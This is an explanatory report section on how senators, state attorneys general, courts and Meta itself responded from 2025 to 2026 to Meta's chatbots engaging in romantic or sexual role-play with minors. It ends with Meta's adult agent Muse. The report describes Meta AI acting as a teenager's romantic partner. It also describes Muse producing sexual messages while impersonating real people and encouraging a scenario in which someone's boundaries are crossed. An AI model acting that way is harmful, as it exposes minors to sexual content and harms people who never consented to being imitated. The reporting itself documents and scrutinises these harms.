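Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Zuckerberg on 29 April 2025, three days after the article appeared. They had sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act in the Senate, a bill to make platforms do more to protect minors. Blackburn and Blumenthal (2025) told Meta to stop deploying any chatbot that could have a sexual or romantic conversation with a minor. They also asked for documents by 13 May showing how Meta had made its decisions about the chatbots, including all relevant internal communications.

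The first demand went well beyond what Meta had done, if TechSpot was right that Meta AI would still play a teenager's romantic partner. The letter also stated as fact that Meta had loosened its rules, although that claim then rested on the Journal's unnamed sources. Asking for the documents was a sensible way to check the claim.

The letter that the South Carolina Attorney General sent on behalf of 28 states followed on 27 May. It put six questions to Meta's chief legal officer, Jennifer Newstead, and asked for answers by 10 June:

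1. Had Meta removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play?
2. Was any such role-play still available on its platforms?
3. Was it available to users under 18?
4. Was it available with characters who identified as under 18?
5. Did Meta intend to end it for users under 18?
6. Did Meta intend to end it with characters who identified as under 18?

Meta could have answered each of these with a yes or a no. The fourth and sixth were probably the most awkward, because adults could still have romantic role-play with high-school-aged characters after Meta's April changes.

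It is unclear whether Meta answered either letter. Both were requests rather than subpoenas, so Meta could legally decline. The internal records the senators wanted began to reach the public only later, through Reuters and New Mexico's lawsuit. Any private reply did not settle the matter, because other senators asked for much the same commitment in August.

Some child-safety groups wanted more than an end to romantic role-play. Common Sense Media, for example, judged Meta AI unsuitable for anyone under 18.

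### Pressure after the Reuters stories

Pressure on Meta grew sharply after 14 August 2025, when Reuters published passages from the company's rulebook. Much of it followed that story rather than the Journal's. On 19 August, ten members of the U.S. Senate (2025), from both parties, sent Zuckerberg 11 questions, due by 1 September. Their letter cites both of Reuters's articles but not the Journal's. They asked whether Meta would commit to keeping its chatbots out of romantic relationships with children, how it had changed its policies that year, and who had approved the original rules.

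The rulebook probably had more effect because Meta could not call its own rules manufactured, as it had the Journal's tests.

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of Meta in August. In a letter dated 18 September (U.S. Senate, 2025), Hawley gave Meta until 17 October to provide the results of all safety testing on children, the number of users under 18 and the hours they spent with the chatbots. He also demanded records of every instance in which the chatbots had encouraged, or failed to block, sexual interactions with children or teenagers. Those records could have shown how many teenagers were affected, which Meta's 0.02% figure does not. It is unclear what Meta handed over.

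Hawley also wrote in his letter that more than 70% of American children "are now using AI chatbots". This appears to overstate the findings of a Common Sense Media survey. The survey found that more than 70% of teenagers had used an AI companion at some point and half used one regularly, according to the Associated Press article *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* (Ortutay, 2025). It covered teenagers rather than all children, and it does not show how many used Meta's chatbots.

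The Federal Trade Commission opened a broader inquiry, demanding information from seven companies about the harm chatbots could do to children and teenagers, Axios reported. Texas had signed the attorneys general's letter in May, and its attorney general later opened his own investigation, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026).

California passed a law that requires chatbot operators to have procedures for users who mention suicide, and to remind minors every three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios that he doubted Congress would pass anything strong, and he opposed a weak federal law that would override state laws.

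### What Meta restricted

Meta announced its next changes at the end of August 2025. It would train its chatbots to refuse any romantic or sexualised conversation with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025). The chatbots would also direct teenagers to professional help instead of discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with them. Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new measures "interim changes".

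The ban on romance was the rule that Blackburn and Blumenthal had asked for in April.

Meta also limited teenagers to characters built for education and creativity, and cut them off from others such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". This restriction, announced in August, implies that some teenagers had still been able to use such characters, despite earlier reports that Meta had barred teen accounts from AI characters. Meta may have blocked the AI Studio site but not the characters inside its other apps, or it may have relaxed the ban.

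On 14 October 2025 Meta said it would hold teenagers' AI chats to the standard of a PG-13 film, the American rating for films that may not suit children under 13. On 17 October it promised that from early 2026 parents would be able to block particular AI characters or switch off one-to-one chats with all of them. Parents would also see what subjects their teenagers discussed with the characters, but not the conversations themselves.

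Ortutay reported that parents would not be able to switch off Meta AI. Meta said the assistant would stay available for information and education, with age-appropriate protections for teenagers. But the Journal's most serious test had involved Meta AI, on an account registered to a 13-year-old.

The film standard is also an odd fit for a chatbot. Many PG-13 films contain a romance, and few people think watching one harms a 13-year-old, but a chatbot that plays the same scene makes the teenager a participant. The August rule against romance therefore matters more than the film rating, and replacing the rule with the rating would be a step backwards.

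Josh Golin, the executive director of Fairplay, was sceptical of the PG-13 announcement, which he said was meant to head off legislation and reassure parents. He may well have been right about the motive, but the ability to switch off characters would still have been useful.

Meta had still not released those controls on 23 January 2026, when it said it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide in the coming weeks. It gave no date for restoring access. Adults could keep using the characters, and teenagers could keep using Meta AI. Fortune (2026) noted that Meta had disclosed the pause quietly, in an update to its October blog post, days before the New Mexico trial.

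The pause covered more people than the April 2025 restrictions, which depended on the birth date on the account. Engadget reported that Meta would also deny access to people who claimed to be adults if its age-prediction software classified them as likely teenagers.

Meta's later announcements dealt mainly with the assistant. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (April 2026) introduced a page where parents who supervise a teen account can see the subjects the teenager raised with Meta AI in the past week. Its examples include school, entertainment, travel, writing, and health and wellbeing, but not romance, so it is unclear how a romantic role-play would appear. If Meta's software filed it under writing or entertainment, a parent would have no reason to ask about it.

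In July 2026 Meta began alerting supervising parents when a teenager's chat with Meta AI suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). The alerts are not designed to catch the sexual role-play that the Journal reported. On 5 October Meta extended parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app, where parents can also choose a stricter "Limited Content" setting (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Both features work only for families that have turned on supervision. Meta said in April that the number of American teenagers enrolled in supervision had more than doubled in a year, but it did not give the number.

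The October update confirms that Meta AI was still open to teenagers. It is less clear whether the pause on characters is still in effect. Meta stopped letting anyone create or edit characters in August 2026, so it was probably not about to bring them back for teenagers. It is also unclear whether Meta still offers the celebrity voices.

The restrictions Meta announced from August 2025 on dealt with what teenagers could reach. The biggest omission is that none of them clearly stops an adult from having romantic role-play with a character that presents itself as a child, which the attorneys general had specifically asked about in May 2025.

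### What the courts ordered

Meta's largest legal defeats over child safety in 2026 came from cases about social media, and nothing on the public record ties the sums involved to chatbots. New Mexico sued in December 2023, three months after Meta released its first chatbots. *Meta’s threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026) traces the case to a profile that state investigators created for a fictional 13-year-old, which soon drew messages and solicitations from adults. The Journal also used an invented teenager to test Meta's safeguards.

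In March 2026 a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, Meta owed $375 million. Meta said it disagreed and would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for an ongoing harm to the community, and ordered the company to pay another $567 million.

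*State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice, summarises the state's main allegations, which concerned false assurances of safety, algorithms that steered children towards harm, weak age checks and addictive design. Chatbots were only a small part of the case.

They may nonetheless have affected what the judge ordered. Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, told Gioino (2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*) that the state had secured "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". His department's briefing lists ten reforms, from time limits to a public education campaign, but does not mention a chatbot ban. Torrez is probably right, since he had every reason to know what his office had won and the list may be incomplete. But the ban's exact terms matter, because it could cover only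 users whom Meta knows to be under 18, or also those it should have identified. According to the briefing, the judge stopped short of requiring strict age verification.

Torrez was comparing his order with a much larger settlement that Meta reached with other states on 26 August 2026. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas announced a separate deal for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). About $5.3 billion of the $17.1 billion depends on whether TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms.

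In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Calvert (2026) explains that the states accused Meta of deceiving the public about risks, building features that encouraged compulsive use, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. This case was not about chatbots either, and neither Calvert's summary of the terms nor Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) mentions a restriction on them. That fits Torrez's complaint that the settlement lacked the ban he had won.

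Meta also agreed to improve the technology that identifies users aged 13 to 17 who have given an adult's birth date. If Meta AI uses it, more teenagers could come under the stricter chatbot rules.

Fairplay welcomed the settlement but complained that it relied too much on tools for parents and did too little to restrict harmful features. The same criticism applies to much of what Meta did about its chatbots in 2026. Torrez and Fairplay both called on Congress to act. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn and Blumenthal had promoted in their letter to Zuckerberg, had cleared a committee in March 2026 and then stalled again.

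### Muse, a chatbot for adults

In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal AI agent that can connect to a user's other services and carry out tasks. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported that it was for people aged 18 and over.

A month later, Reece Rogers of WIRED asked Muse for sexually explicit messages and got them. Meta did not call this a mistake. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said adults could choose to have such conversations and the company did not block lawful adult behaviour, according to *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of WIRED's reporting. Creators on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, then complained that Meta restricted their accounts while its own product produced sexually explicit messages. Meta replied that an adult's private chat with an AI was different from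 promoting sexual services on a social network.

On 12 November, *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) reported in 404 Media that Muse would also exchange sexual messages while playing real people. A woman named Vanniall tested whether it would stop a scenario in which a fan pushed past someone's boundaries, and it encouraged the behaviour. This differs from explicit chat between consenting adults because the person Muse imitates has not consented. Meta had faced a similar problem in 2025, when its assistant played John Cena in sexual scenes, although Cena had licensed his voice.

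According to 林, Muse's terms set a minimum age of 18, or higher where local law requires, and prohibit the sexual exploitation of minors. That prohibition should also rule out sexual role-play with characters who pose as children, though the terms do not show how Muse responds when an adult asks for it.

In principle, this arrangement is close to what Meta's safety staff wanted before the Journal's investigation. Muse is a product for adults that allows explicit conversation, while Meta AI remains open to teenagers under stricter rules. The separation still depends on Meta's ability to distinguish minors from adults.
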